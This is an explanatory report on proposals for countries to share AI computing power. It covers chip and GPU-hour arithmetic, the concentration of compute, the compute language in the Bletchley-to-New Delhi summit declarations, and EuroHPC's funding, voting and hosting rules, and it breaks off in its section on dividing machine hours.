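# International proposals to share computing power and infrastructure for AI

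## What computing power for AI is, and how countries can share it

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models and, by extension, the machines that supply it. A few companies, most of them American, own most of it. Since 2023, governments, the United Nations and research bodies have proposed several ways for countries to share compute: buying supercomputers together, paying into a common fund, lending machine time, subsidising access and building a joint research centre. Some of these schemes already run machines, while others are still only plans. Many involve public compute, which governments pay for wholly or partly and allocate under public rules rather than by price alone.

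### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding many numbers at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which descends from chips that draw images on screens. AI chips are faster and more efficient at AI calculations but slower and less efficient at other work, according to *AI Chips*, by the Georgetown think tank CSET. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to research group Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and most of the large AI companies want more than they can get.

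An Nvidia server holds eight H100 chips, and a cluster links many servers through a fast network so that they can work on one job. The data centre is the building that houses them, with its power supply and cooling. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs needs 1.31 megawatts for the computers alone, and between 1.57 and 2.35 megawatts for the whole facility. The higher figure is typical of less efficient buildings in hot countries.

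Chips differ so much in speed that counting them can mislead, so analysts convert the counts to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak speed about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses peak speeds, but how useful a chip is in practice depends on the job.

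### What training, fine-tuning and running a model need

Training a model means repeatedly feeding it data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning continues this process on a trained model, using far less data, to adapt it to a language or a task. Running a model computes answers without changing the parameters. Computation is commonly measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives each model's training compute in this unit, combining initial training and fine-tuning.

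A standard rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the data. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 chip is rated at about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second. Real jobs achieve less, so *AI Sovereignty* (2026) multiplies rated compute by 0.4 to get operational compute. At that rate, the training run takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour). Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens takes about 290 GPU-hours.

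Running the model takes little computing power per answer, but the demand is continuous. The blog post *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing*, by sgopaluni, uses the example of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model takes up 140 gigabytes of memory and an H100 chip has 80, so each copy needs two chips. Keeping one copy available all year uses 17,520 GPU-hours, sixty times as many as the fine-tuning job.

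A sharing scheme can grant one user a few hundred GPU-hours much more easily than millions, and the largest training runs keep growing. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, about 33% to longer runs, and the rest to better chips. A shared machine would struggle to support the largest runs because it would have to turn away all other users for months.

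### How much a machine supplies in a year

The yearly supply of a machine follows from three numbers:

GPU-hours per year = chips × 8,760 × share of time in use

A year has 8,760 hours, so a machine with 1,000 chips, in use 70% of the time, supplies 1,000 × 8,760 × 0.7 = 6.13 million GPU-hours a year. At the H100's release price, the chips alone would cost $34 million. The training run above would use 71% of the year's supply. If the owner instead divided a tenth of the supply among 100 teams of foreign researchers, each team would get about 6,100 GPU-hours. That is enough for about twenty fine-tuning jobs of the size above, or to run one copy of the model for a little over four months.

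Raising the last term in the formula, the utilization rate, from 70% to 85% adds 1.3 million GPU-hours, as much as buying 214 more chips and running them at 70%. However, the formula measures hours rather than work done. An Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017, has about an eighth of the H100's peak sixteen-bit speed, so recipients can't tell how much computing power a promise of GPU-hours provides unless the donor names the chip.

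### Who has the compute

The newest estimates of each country's share of AI compute come from tracking chip shipments. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the last main step of manufacture, and customs records show roughly where they go next. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from such records that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for the rest of the world (summarized in *Geopolitics of AI*). *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same analysis, adds that the American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's chips by number, well above its share of compute, because Chinese buyers rely on less powerful chips. Smuggling makes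 any figure for China uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into the country through 2025.

Older counts of supercomputers show the same pattern. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) puts China's share of cluster performance at about 15%. Both figures come from a dataset that covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the dataset's Chinese entries as lower bounds. A count of data centres in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) covers somewhat more. It includes more than 60 very large sites that were operating or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China, with a total of about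 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's AI compute.

Rich countries outside these two have surprisingly little AI compute. All the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to hold less than one site that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in Indiana, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found no major operating site on public record in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Two Indian officials, Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, wrote that high-income countries host 86% of the top supercomputers, while low-income countries have under 0.1% of data-centre capacity. Their figures, which appear in The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*, cover all computing, not just AI. Thailand, a middle-income country, has a scientific supercomputer, TARA, with 28 V100 chips, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*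 (2026). Their combined peak speed is lower than that of four H100s.

One census grouped countries by the GPUs that anyone can rent there from public cloud companies. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the three groups: a "Compute North" with enough infrastructure to develop AI, a "Compute South" whose chips are suited mainly to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful AI compute. People in the last group still use AI. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) counts users in nearly 150 countries, who reach it over the internet on machines elsewhere.

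Ownership of AI computing power is about as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. These figures count chips by owner, regardless of where they are or who rents them. OpenAI owns very little of the computing power it uses, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. In the 2025 data on clusters, companies held about 80% of total performance, up from 40% in 2019, and governments and universities held most of the rest.

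In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish activities on a country's territory from those of firms headquartered there, and conclude that neither location nor headquarters alone gives the government control. This matters for shared compute because a state can host a large American-owned data centre and have no more say over its use than any other customer.

### Why countries might share

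The most obvious reason to share computing power is cost. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and few states would pay for that alone (the figures are given with the proposals for a joint centre). But sharing is unlikely to make the hardware cheaper. In Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's financial model of commercial data centres, computing equipment makes up most of the capital cost and sells at similar prices worldwide. Time had the largest effect on the model's results. A one-year delay cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, so a group of countries may gain most by building wherever they can get a grid connection soonest. Speed also matters because the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that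 pace holds, a machine of fixed size that takes three years to deliver will be about one-fifteenth as large, relative to quarterly sales at the time, as it was when the partners agreed on it.

Using existing machines more fully is a cheaper aim. Unused GPU-hours can't be saved for later, and chips become outdated quickly. The median gap between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. If a country's own researchers leave a third of a machine's hours unused, the country loses little by lending those hours to others. Sharing helps less if everyone wants the machine in the same weeks.

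Supporters also want research that does not depend on companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes the choice in many countries as one between running limited models on ordinary servers and sending data to a foreign provider. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, that even an openly licensed model can stay out of reach for people who lack the computers, data and skills to run it. They recommend a public strategy for access to compute. Outside safety researchers who want to look inside a model, or retrain it to test a safeguard, likewise need chips that the model's developer does not control. They also need the model's parameters, which the developers of the strongest models keep private.

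Supporting local languages requires less computing power, and the arithmetic above suggests that a small grant could pay for fine-tuning an existing model. Companies have weak commercial reasons to serve languages with few paying users, and Bhatia and Deb call shared computing platforms and multilingual models "foundational" for non-English settings. Text and speech in these languages may well be scarcer than computing power, and Stinckwich and colleagues want to fund them as public infrastructure.

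Dependence on foreign suppliers is another concern. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. That may be true of a continent, but a small country that joins a shared machine mostly comes to depend on the host state instead of a cloud company, and the chips still come from TSMC either way. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the terms on which the country joins.

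### Five ways to share

Countries that share compute need terms for its use because the supply is limited. Unlike an idea, which can be copied without taking it from its owner, a GPU-hour used by one team is unavailable to every other team. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies to AI the work of Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. She found that the groups that lasted had clear rules on who could take from the resource, how much they could take, and what they had to contribute. On this account, an arrangement that lets members take without contributing is unstable. Proposals for sharing AI compute set these rules in five main ways.

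Under joint ownership, several states pay for a machine and divide its hours, either according to what each contributed or through an access call, an open competition in which users apply for time. Partners must commit money years before the machine runs its first job, and all but the host must accept that it will be in another country. In return, each partner has a right to a share of the hours. The host supplies the site, power and staff, and must make a binding commitment not to shut the others out. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, works on this model.

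A country or institution can share computing power by letting applicants from abroad use part of a machine it continues to own. The host gives up hours that its own researchers could have used, and must vet the applicants and help them get their software running. Applicants pay little or nothing, but they need a good network connection, the skill to write a successful application, and willingness to place their data under the host's laws. The host can end the arrangement whenever its politics change.

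In a pooled fund, contributors give money and a common board decides who gets it. Donors lose the final say over individual grants, which is a real sacrifice for governments used to giving aid under their own name. Recipients must show a need and a workable plan, and later account for their spending. A fund doesn't increase the supply of chips, so it has to buy computing time or hardware in the same tight market as everyone else.

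Lending or donating computing time is the lightest commitment. The donor gives a set number of GPU-hours on its machine or compute credits (prepaid cloud computing), usually for a fixed period and often for one project. If the hours would otherwise go unused, the donor pays for little more than electricity. The recipient has to work with the donor's system and be ready when the time becomes available, because unused credits expire. The BigScience collaboration used public grants of supercomputer time to train openly licensed language models. However, a team that builds its software around one company's cloud may end up paying for it when the credits run out.

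Countries can link their machines while each keeps ownership of its own. In the simpler version, a common portal sends each job to a site with spare capacity, which requires shared logins, compatible software and an agreed way of settling accounts between sites. Spreading one training run over several sites is harder because chips in a cluster exchange results constantly and long-distance connections are slow. Federated learning reduces this traffic. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a coordinator, which averages them and returns the result for the next round. This lets hospitals or ministries train a model together without handing over their records. Linking can put idle machines to use, but each participant has to contribute a machine. A country in the Compute Desert has none, so it benefits only if another member gives it computing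 time.

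## What governments promised at the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

A country without its own computing hardware for AI depends on what other governments and companies agree to supply. The broadest international agreements on AI have come from four summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea and Britain the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Each produced a non-binding declaration. Compute is absent from the first two, appears in a list in the third, and is the underlying subject of one heading in the fourth. None of them specifies an amount of money, chips or GPU-hours for compute.

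Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) compared the four texts and their endorsers in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. The table uses their figures for the first three summits and the official list for New Delhi.

| Declaration | Compute or shared infrastructure | Money, machines, deadline or responsible body | Endorsers | Notable absences |
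|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Nothing specific | None for compute | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul, 2024 | Nothing specific | None for compute | 10 countries and the EU | China, India, Brazil |
| Paris, 2025 | One item in a list of areas to support | A public-interest AI initiative, with no sum attached | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
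| New Delhi, 2026 | A section on "democratizing AI resources" | None | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Nigeria, South Africa |

### Bletchley and Seoul

At Bletchley, governments including those of the United States and China agreed on what the UK government (2023) called a "shared understanding of the opportunities and risks posed by frontier AI". They worried about what the most capable models might do, so they planned to test new models before release, and several countries set up AI safety institutes to do this. For developing countries, the agreement had only a sentence welcoming help with AI "capacity building", a term that could cover anything from a training course to a data centre.

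A smaller group met in Seoul to discuss much the same subject. Leaders backed creating more safety institutes and a research network to connect them. They also recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*. Sixteen companies signed separate, voluntary safety commitments.

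This agenda touched on compute indirectly. Testing a large model takes chips and skilled staff, and Singh and colleagues point out that often only big technology companies and state-backed institutes can do it. A government that can't run its own tests has to rely on other people's results.

### Paris and the public-interest fund

Compute first appeared in the series at the Paris summit, as the fifth of eight areas in which a new "Public interest AI Initiative" would support projects. The others include data, audit, talent and financing. The initiative would also support digital public goods, meaning software, data and models that anyone may use under an open licence. The passage that Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* reproduces does not specify how much compute the initiative would supply, or to whom.

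The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. The British government objected that it was unclear on global governance and did too little about national security. Singh and colleagues infer from the vice president's speech that the United States wanted the discussion to turn to AI's opportunities and thought Europe regulated too much. Neither objection was about sharing compute.

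A smaller group went further in a side document, the Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest. Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted* (2025) lists ten countries: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. They backed a global initiative that would provide "structured access" to datasets, models, compute and auditing tools, and gave themselves until 30 June 2025 to identify their contributions and agree on shared objectives. Although this deadline was only for deciding what to contribute, none of the four summit declarations goes even this far on compute.

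The money was to come through Current AI, a public-interest fund launched at the same summit. The fund announced $400 million in initial commitments from the French government, foundations and companies, and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. At the 2022 release price, $400 million would buy about 11,800 H100 chips, with nothing left for servers, buildings or electricity. But the fund is meant to support much more than hardware, and its founder, Martin Tisné, has doubts about putting compute first.

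Tisné explained these doubts at a session in New Delhi, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Tisné said that compute is critical but that it is possible to "overplay it", and that some countries already have data centres running far below capacity. Tisné wanted more money for two neglected things: ways to share personal data without giving up privacy, and the small open-source components that volunteers maintain and much larger projects depend on. ROOST, which makes open-source tools for online safety and is part of Current AI, funds some of those components.

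Current AI's first product fits these priorities. Tisné announced it for 20 February 2026, a year after the fund's launch, and described it as open hardware for linguistic diversity. OpenUK's *AI Impact Summit 2026 AI Openness Report* (2026) also lists a Current AI working paper on a prototype local AI device. None of this work adds to the supply of shared compute. A local device can run a small model where there is no data centre, but training a model still requires a cluster.

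Some campaigners had expected more from the Paris summit. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) says that many civil society groups wanted it to focus on competition as well as the public interest, and that they argued efforts to build an open alternative would fail without that focus. Their argument is stronger for compute than for most other resources, because five companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute and a fund that buys cloud time is likely to pay one of them.

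### What India wanted from New Delhi

India wanted a more practical result. It divided the preparations among seven working groups. India, represented by the senior official Saurabh Garg, chaired the group on "democratizing AI resources" with Kenya and Egypt. The group first met on 6 November 2025, about fifteen weeks before the leaders did, in a 90-minute online session. Members then had a week to send written comments.

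The group's opening paper, in the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting* (2025), asked what "practical pathways" governments could use to pool and share AI infrastructure. It argued that shared compute hubs would spread out the carbon emissions of existing clusters and open new markets for AI. It also proposed treating compute, datasets and models as global public goods, by analogy with the digital identity and payment systems that India built as public infrastructure.

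The analogy fits datasets and models, which anyone can copy, better than it fits GPU-hours. To open up compute, somebody has to give up hours or pay for more machines, and a general principle does not determine who.

Abhishek Singh, chief executive of India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, told a meeting before the summit that India also favoured a global funding facility and had put it on the agenda. According to TelecomLive's *India keen on global repository of AI use cases, ‘AI commons’*, Singh also planned an international "AI commons" that would include compute. The summit declaration contains no funding facility, and the commons would emerge without compute.

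### The New Delhi Declaration

The official text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) does not contain the word "compute". In its section on democratising AI resources, governments call robust digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity prerequisites for using AI, and recognise the importance of "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources". They only "take note of" the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, and stress that it is not binding.

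"Taking note" of something is weak diplomatic language that, in United Nations usage, signals neither approval nor disapproval. This was not a UN text, but the diplomats who drafted it would have known the convention. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which is about two pages long.

The declaration's section on science comes closer to actual sharing. Governments recognise that making AI research infrastructure more available can help scientists across countries. They also take note of an International Network of AI for Science Institutions, a voluntary platform through which members would "pool AI research capabilities". Members would decide whether to include computing time or only expertise and data, and the declaration sets no budget or start date for the network.

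Reports differ on how many endorsed the declaration, partly because governments kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) counted 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 by 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU. Others counted every endorser as a country, including the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), which gives 92 "countries". The official list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency.

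The United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom are all on the list of countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Only 12 of Africa's 54 states are, although the hosts presented the summit as one for the developing world. Nigeria, which had joined the Paris Charter a year earlier, and South Africa are not on the list. Absence from the list is not a public refusal like those of Washington and London in Paris, and may only reflect slow paperwork.

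### The charter and the MAITRI platform

Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations that endorsed the charter, a little over a quarter of the number behind the declaration. The charter aims to promote access to foundational AI resources, support innovation that suits local needs, and strengthen resilient AI ecosystems. Under the declaration, all this should respect national laws, so a host country could endorse the charter and still apply its own export controls and data rules to foreigners who ask for computing time.

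In the podcast *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, whose notes summarise the working group's results, Singh and Garg (2026) present the charter as a collective commitment that the summit adopted in its final declaration. The declaration's wording does not support that. Singh and Garg also report that more than 30 countries took part in the group, and that its agenda grew out of consultations with them rather than from the positions of the leading AI powers. Participants worried about the concentration of compute, poor access to data and dependence on foreign platforms. Garg told the New Delhi session that most countries wanted "agency" in AI as well as access to it.

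The word "diffusion" in the charter's title was disputed. In the article in The Statesman, two Indian officials used "democratic diffusion" to mean a shift from concentrated resources to capabilities spread across many countries. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds public-interest AI, told the same session as Garg that "AI diffusion" sounded too much like trickle-down economics. Dhar argued that concentrating chips and data in a few places and waiting for everyone else to benefit is passive, and that someone has to build institutions that put the resources within reach. Dhar was criticising technology executives who had used the phrase that week, but the objection also applies to the charter, at least as the declaration describes it, because that description leaves open who would carry out the diffusion.

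The working group's second result was MAITRI (Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure), which remains a design. The name is also the Hindi word for friendship. Garg described MAITRI as a platform for sharing compute, data and models, which countries could adopt in parts and adapt to their own laws. The aim was to use existing machines more fully and to lower the cost of arranging access. This is close to linking national machines through a common portal.

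MAITRI does not appear in the declaration or on the official list in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*. When asked how India would ration or price compute for public-interest users, Garg said the focus was on "intelligent prioritization" but gave no price or rule. A portal needs such rules before it can route any computing jobs. It also needs members with spare computing hours, and no country offered any at the session.

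### The Global AI Impact Commons

Abhishek Singh had once described the global AI commons as including compute, but shortly before the summit he defined it as "a repository of use cases for AI in key sectors". The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a global AI commons* observes that this plan is more modest than the name suggests. Basu (2026), in *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, quotes Singh's hope that the applications in it would be "interoperable and available to the global community". The declaration also mentions a Trusted AI Commons, a separate collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices for making AI secure and reliable.

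According to Singh and colleagues, each entry in the Impact Commons describes an AI system that has already measurably benefited people such as farmers, students or patients. Entries follow a standard format that covers the project's results, its partners and the technical, financial and human resources it needed. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that needs few resources and suits countries that share India's common-law tradition. African courts are now trying it out.

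This could help with compute indirectly. A ministry that knows what a working system requires can ask a donor for a specific number of GPU-hours, or discover that it needs very few. But the commons itself provides no computing power. Its future is also uncertain. Singh and colleagues, whose think tank helped to build it, write that it needs permanent staff to check and update entries, stable funding and an institution to run it. They also want it to include failures, and an entry on a data centre that stood empty would probably be among the most useful.

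### The working report on compute

*Opening Up Computational Resources for New AI Futures* is the only New Delhi document devoted to compute. Garg launched it on 20 February 2026, the day after the leaders met. Kalpa Impact, an organisation that works on technology for the public good, prepared the report while advising the working group, and the Rockefeller Foundation supported the work. The team released it as a working version, which no government had to endorse, and asked for comments over the following months.

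Devdiscourse's *India AI Summit Launches Report to Democratise Compute for Global South* (2026) describes the four-part roadmap from the launch session: public and philanthropic money to reduce the risk for early users, shared regional infrastructure, compatible rules, and cooperation among developing countries. The roadmap has no budget, site or lead organisation. Dhar asked which institutions should be built within twelve months to connect these parts, but the session ended without an answer.

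Shikoh Gitau, founder of the Kenyan technology company Qhala, made the most concrete contribution. Tired of hearing governments ask for GPUs without being able to say how many, Gitau presented an index of African demand. It estimated that the continent needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for training and research and has about 125,000, or 5%. Gitau said that one potential donor, the United Nations Development Programme in Italy, had talked of 1.5 million hours in response.

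Gitau's estimate of 2.5 million GPU-hours is surprisingly small. About 410 chips running at 70% utilisation could supply that in a year, and they would cost around $14 million at the H100's release price. India's public pool of more than 38,000 GPUs could cover it with roughly 1% of its hours. But it is less than the 4.4 million GPU-hours needed to train a single model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Gitau must be assuming that African teams will mostly fine-tune and run models that others have trained, and does not specify the type of chip.

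Gitau also warned against sending hardware too early. While working on digital projects for the African Development Bank, Gitau had seen computers that had still not been switched on three years after delivery. A second index therefore rates whether a country has the electricity, skills, data and uses to make a compute facility worthwhile. Nigeria comes first on demand but has trouble with power supply and institutions. This matches Tisné's concern about idle data centres, and suggests that lending time on a working machine abroad may often be a better first step than building a new one.

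Shaun Seow, who heads the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, thought it impractical for India and Indonesia to share compute because a signal between them takes 50 to 100 milliseconds. That is a fair concern for services that have to respond almost instantly and for training runs spread across both countries. It matters much less for a fine-tuning job, which runs for hours inside one cluster. Laws that require data to stay in the country are probably the bigger obstacle. Seow proposed instead that charities and research groups combine their demand, negotiate lower prices with cloud companies and subsidise the remaining cost.

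### The G7 and G20

Two smaller groups of governments used similar language in 2025. One was the G7, a group of large rich democracies, whose leaders met in Canada in June and issued a statement on AI and prosperity. They promised to keep supporting programmes that help smaller companies adopt AI, including by giving them access to compute, though they mainly meant companies in their own countries.

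The G20, which includes China, India, Brazil and South Africa, went further in Johannesburg in November. Its declaration welcomed an AI for Africa Initiative, whose aims include greater access to computing power. The initiative is a voluntary platform, and the declaration specified no amount of compute for it. The United States, which hosts by far the most AI compute, boycotted the summit and took no part in the promise.

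### Whether voluntary wording was worth it

Critics of the New Delhi summit say it produced large sums for private data centres and few obligations for governments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Companies announced more than $200 billion of AI investment. The Indian conglomerate Reliance alone pledged $110 billion over seven years, and its rival Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. These are commercial plans for data centres in India, and they give other countries no right to use the facilities. The UN Secretary-General appealed in New Delhi for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, about one-seventieth of the investment that companies announced, but nobody at the summit was obliged to respond.

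*What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) makes a related criticism, that poorer countries continue to offer their land, resources and people to help companies expand AI. The title of a Deccan Herald opinion article on the working group states its demand: *AI summit democratisation must mean power not just access*. Even a generous grant of GPU-hours would not meet that demand, because the owner of the machine would still decide when the grant ended.

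Defenders of the declaration emphasize who endorsed it. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) calls it "a great sign" that the United States, China, the EU, India, the United Kingdom and Russia all did. About 82% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States or China, so an agreement without them would leave out most of the supply. The American delegation said in New Delhi that it strongly disagreed with any mechanism for the global governance of AI, so the United States would almost certainly not have endorsed a binding text.

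It is less clear that the voluntary wording won that signature, because the Paris statement was voluntary too and the Americans and British still refused to sign it. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's, which used the phrase "secure and trusted AI" instead. The American government had also wanted more attention to AI's opportunities, and India built its summit around them. The change of subject may well have mattered as much as the lack of obligations.

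A government's signature does not bind the companies that own the chips. Thirteen AI developers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed their own New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems, and to test those systems better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. According to the South Centre, the companies are to report their progress through an existing voluntary scheme. Amazon and Meta are among the five companies with most of the world's AI compute, but neither commitment includes sharing it.

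The charter had a separate and much shorter list of endorsers. Those governments could also have pledged computing hours to one another without risking the broad consensus behind the main declaration, which included the United States and China. The ten Paris Charter countries had tried something similar with their June 2025 deadline.

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The New Delhi endorsers set it no specific task on compute and expressed only a hope of "translating these aspirations into concrete actions". In one of the Carnegie India essays, Tejas Bharadwaj suggests that the Swiss open talks on an institution to audit AI models independently, modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. The institution would need a good deal of compute, but to test models rather than to lend to countries that have none.

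## EuroHPC: supercomputers bought and used jointly by 39 states

The summit declarations did not specify who would pay for shared compute, who would run it or who would get computing time. EuroHPC, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, has binding rules on all three. The EU and a group of European states founded it in 2018 to buy supercomputers together. By October 2026 it had 39 participating states, the newest being Canada. McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, counts 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 AI Factories in the network. An AI Factory is a EuroHPC site that combines an AI-ready supercomputer with support for start-ups, smaller companies and researchers.

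### Legal form and money

EuroHPC is a joint undertaking, a body that the EU sets up under its treaties to run a technology programme with outside partners. It can own a supercomputer, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The Council of the European Union set its main rules in *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which replaced the founding law of 2018. Under these rules, EuroHPC exists until the end of 2033. It must launch its tenders and grant competitions by the end of 2027, or 2028 in justified cases, because its money comes from the EU budget for 2021 to 2027.

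Under the regulation, the EU contributes up to €3.08 billion. About €1.98 billion comes from the Digital Europe Programme (mainly for machines), €900 million from the research programme Horizon Europe, and €200 million from a fund for network connections. The participating states must together match the EU's contribution, and industry associations add at least €900 million, partly in kind. The European Commission's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* rounds the total to €7 billion. Politico later put the budget at €8.2 billion, according to Slashdot's *Canada to Join EU Network of Supercomputers* (2026).

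States pool less of their money in EuroHPC than its joint structure suggests. Each state decides how much to offer, can spend it on a machine at home or on its own researchers, and may veto the use of its money for applicants from its own territory. Governments therefore keep the final say over their own contributions, which is the main thing they would give up in a pooled fund. Most of the pooling happens through the EU budget, which pays for computing hours that users in every member state can compete for.

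### Who decides

The governing board has one representative of the European Commission, who acts for the EU, and one from each participating state. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they vote, and the EU casts half of all votes as a single block. The EU can therefore stop any decision, but it needs votes from participating states to pass one.

How the states divide the other half of the votes depends on the subject. For access rules, commercial fees and new members, every state has an equal vote, and a proposal needs at least half of those votes as well as the EU's. Only EU member states vote on which machines to buy and where to put them. At least 55% of them, representing 65% of their combined population, must agree. For the contract to buy a particular machine, and later for its sale or transfer, states vote in proportion to their contributions to that machine, and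 a decision needs 75% of all votes.

So Malta has as much influence as Germany over who may use the machines, but much less over where they are installed. Industry associations can attend meetings but not vote. These rules date from 2021, and some details may have changed since, because the January 2026 amendment revised the board's rules, according to a Council of the European Union note.

### How a host gets a machine

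The process starts when the board invites supercomputing centres to apply. A centre needs the backing of its government or of several governments that have formed a consortium. The board compares the applicants' buildings, security, network connections, experience, quality of service and estimated costs over the machine's lifetime. An applicant must also provide a written commitment from its government to pay whatever the EU does not.

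EuroHPC then signs a hosting agreement with the winner and only afterwards looks for a supplier. The board can restrict which suppliers may bid for security reasons. After installation, the machine has to pass an acceptance test. A state that already hosts one of the larger machines can't compete for a next-generation one until at least five years after its selection, which spreads the sites among states.

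The main danger of joint ownership is that the host shuts its partners out. The hosting agreement therefore requires the host to give outside users access and to have its operating costs and users' hours audited. EU law governs the agreement, and the EU's Court of Justice settles disputes. This would be hard to copy elsewhere. For example, India, Kenya and Egypt, whose officials led the working group before the New Delhi summit, have no common court that could order a host to let foreign users in.

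Under the Council's 2021 regulation, ownership, costs and machine time depend on the type of machine:

| Type of machine | Owner | Most the EU pays | EU share of machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end: at least 10¹⁸ operations a second | EuroHPC | 50% of purchase and running costs | Up to 50% |
| Mid-range: up to ten times slower | EuroHPC together with the host's side | 35% of purchase and running costs | Up to 35% |
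| Industrial-grade: extra security for companies | EuroHPC, alone or with private partners | 35% of purchase costs | Up to 35% |
| Quantum computer | EuroHPC | 50% of purchase and running costs | Up to 50% |

The host country, or its private partners in the case of an industrial-grade machine, pays the rest. After five years, the host can take ownership of a high-end machine by paying its remaining value. By then it is old for AI work. The EU can help upgrade a machine once, at a cost of no more than 30% of the original purchase price.

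### Dividing the hours

The EU's share of the computing time matches its share of the cost. If it pays 40% of a high-end machine's lifetime cost, it gets 40% of the time. The host state gets the rest, and the members of a consortium divide their part as they like.

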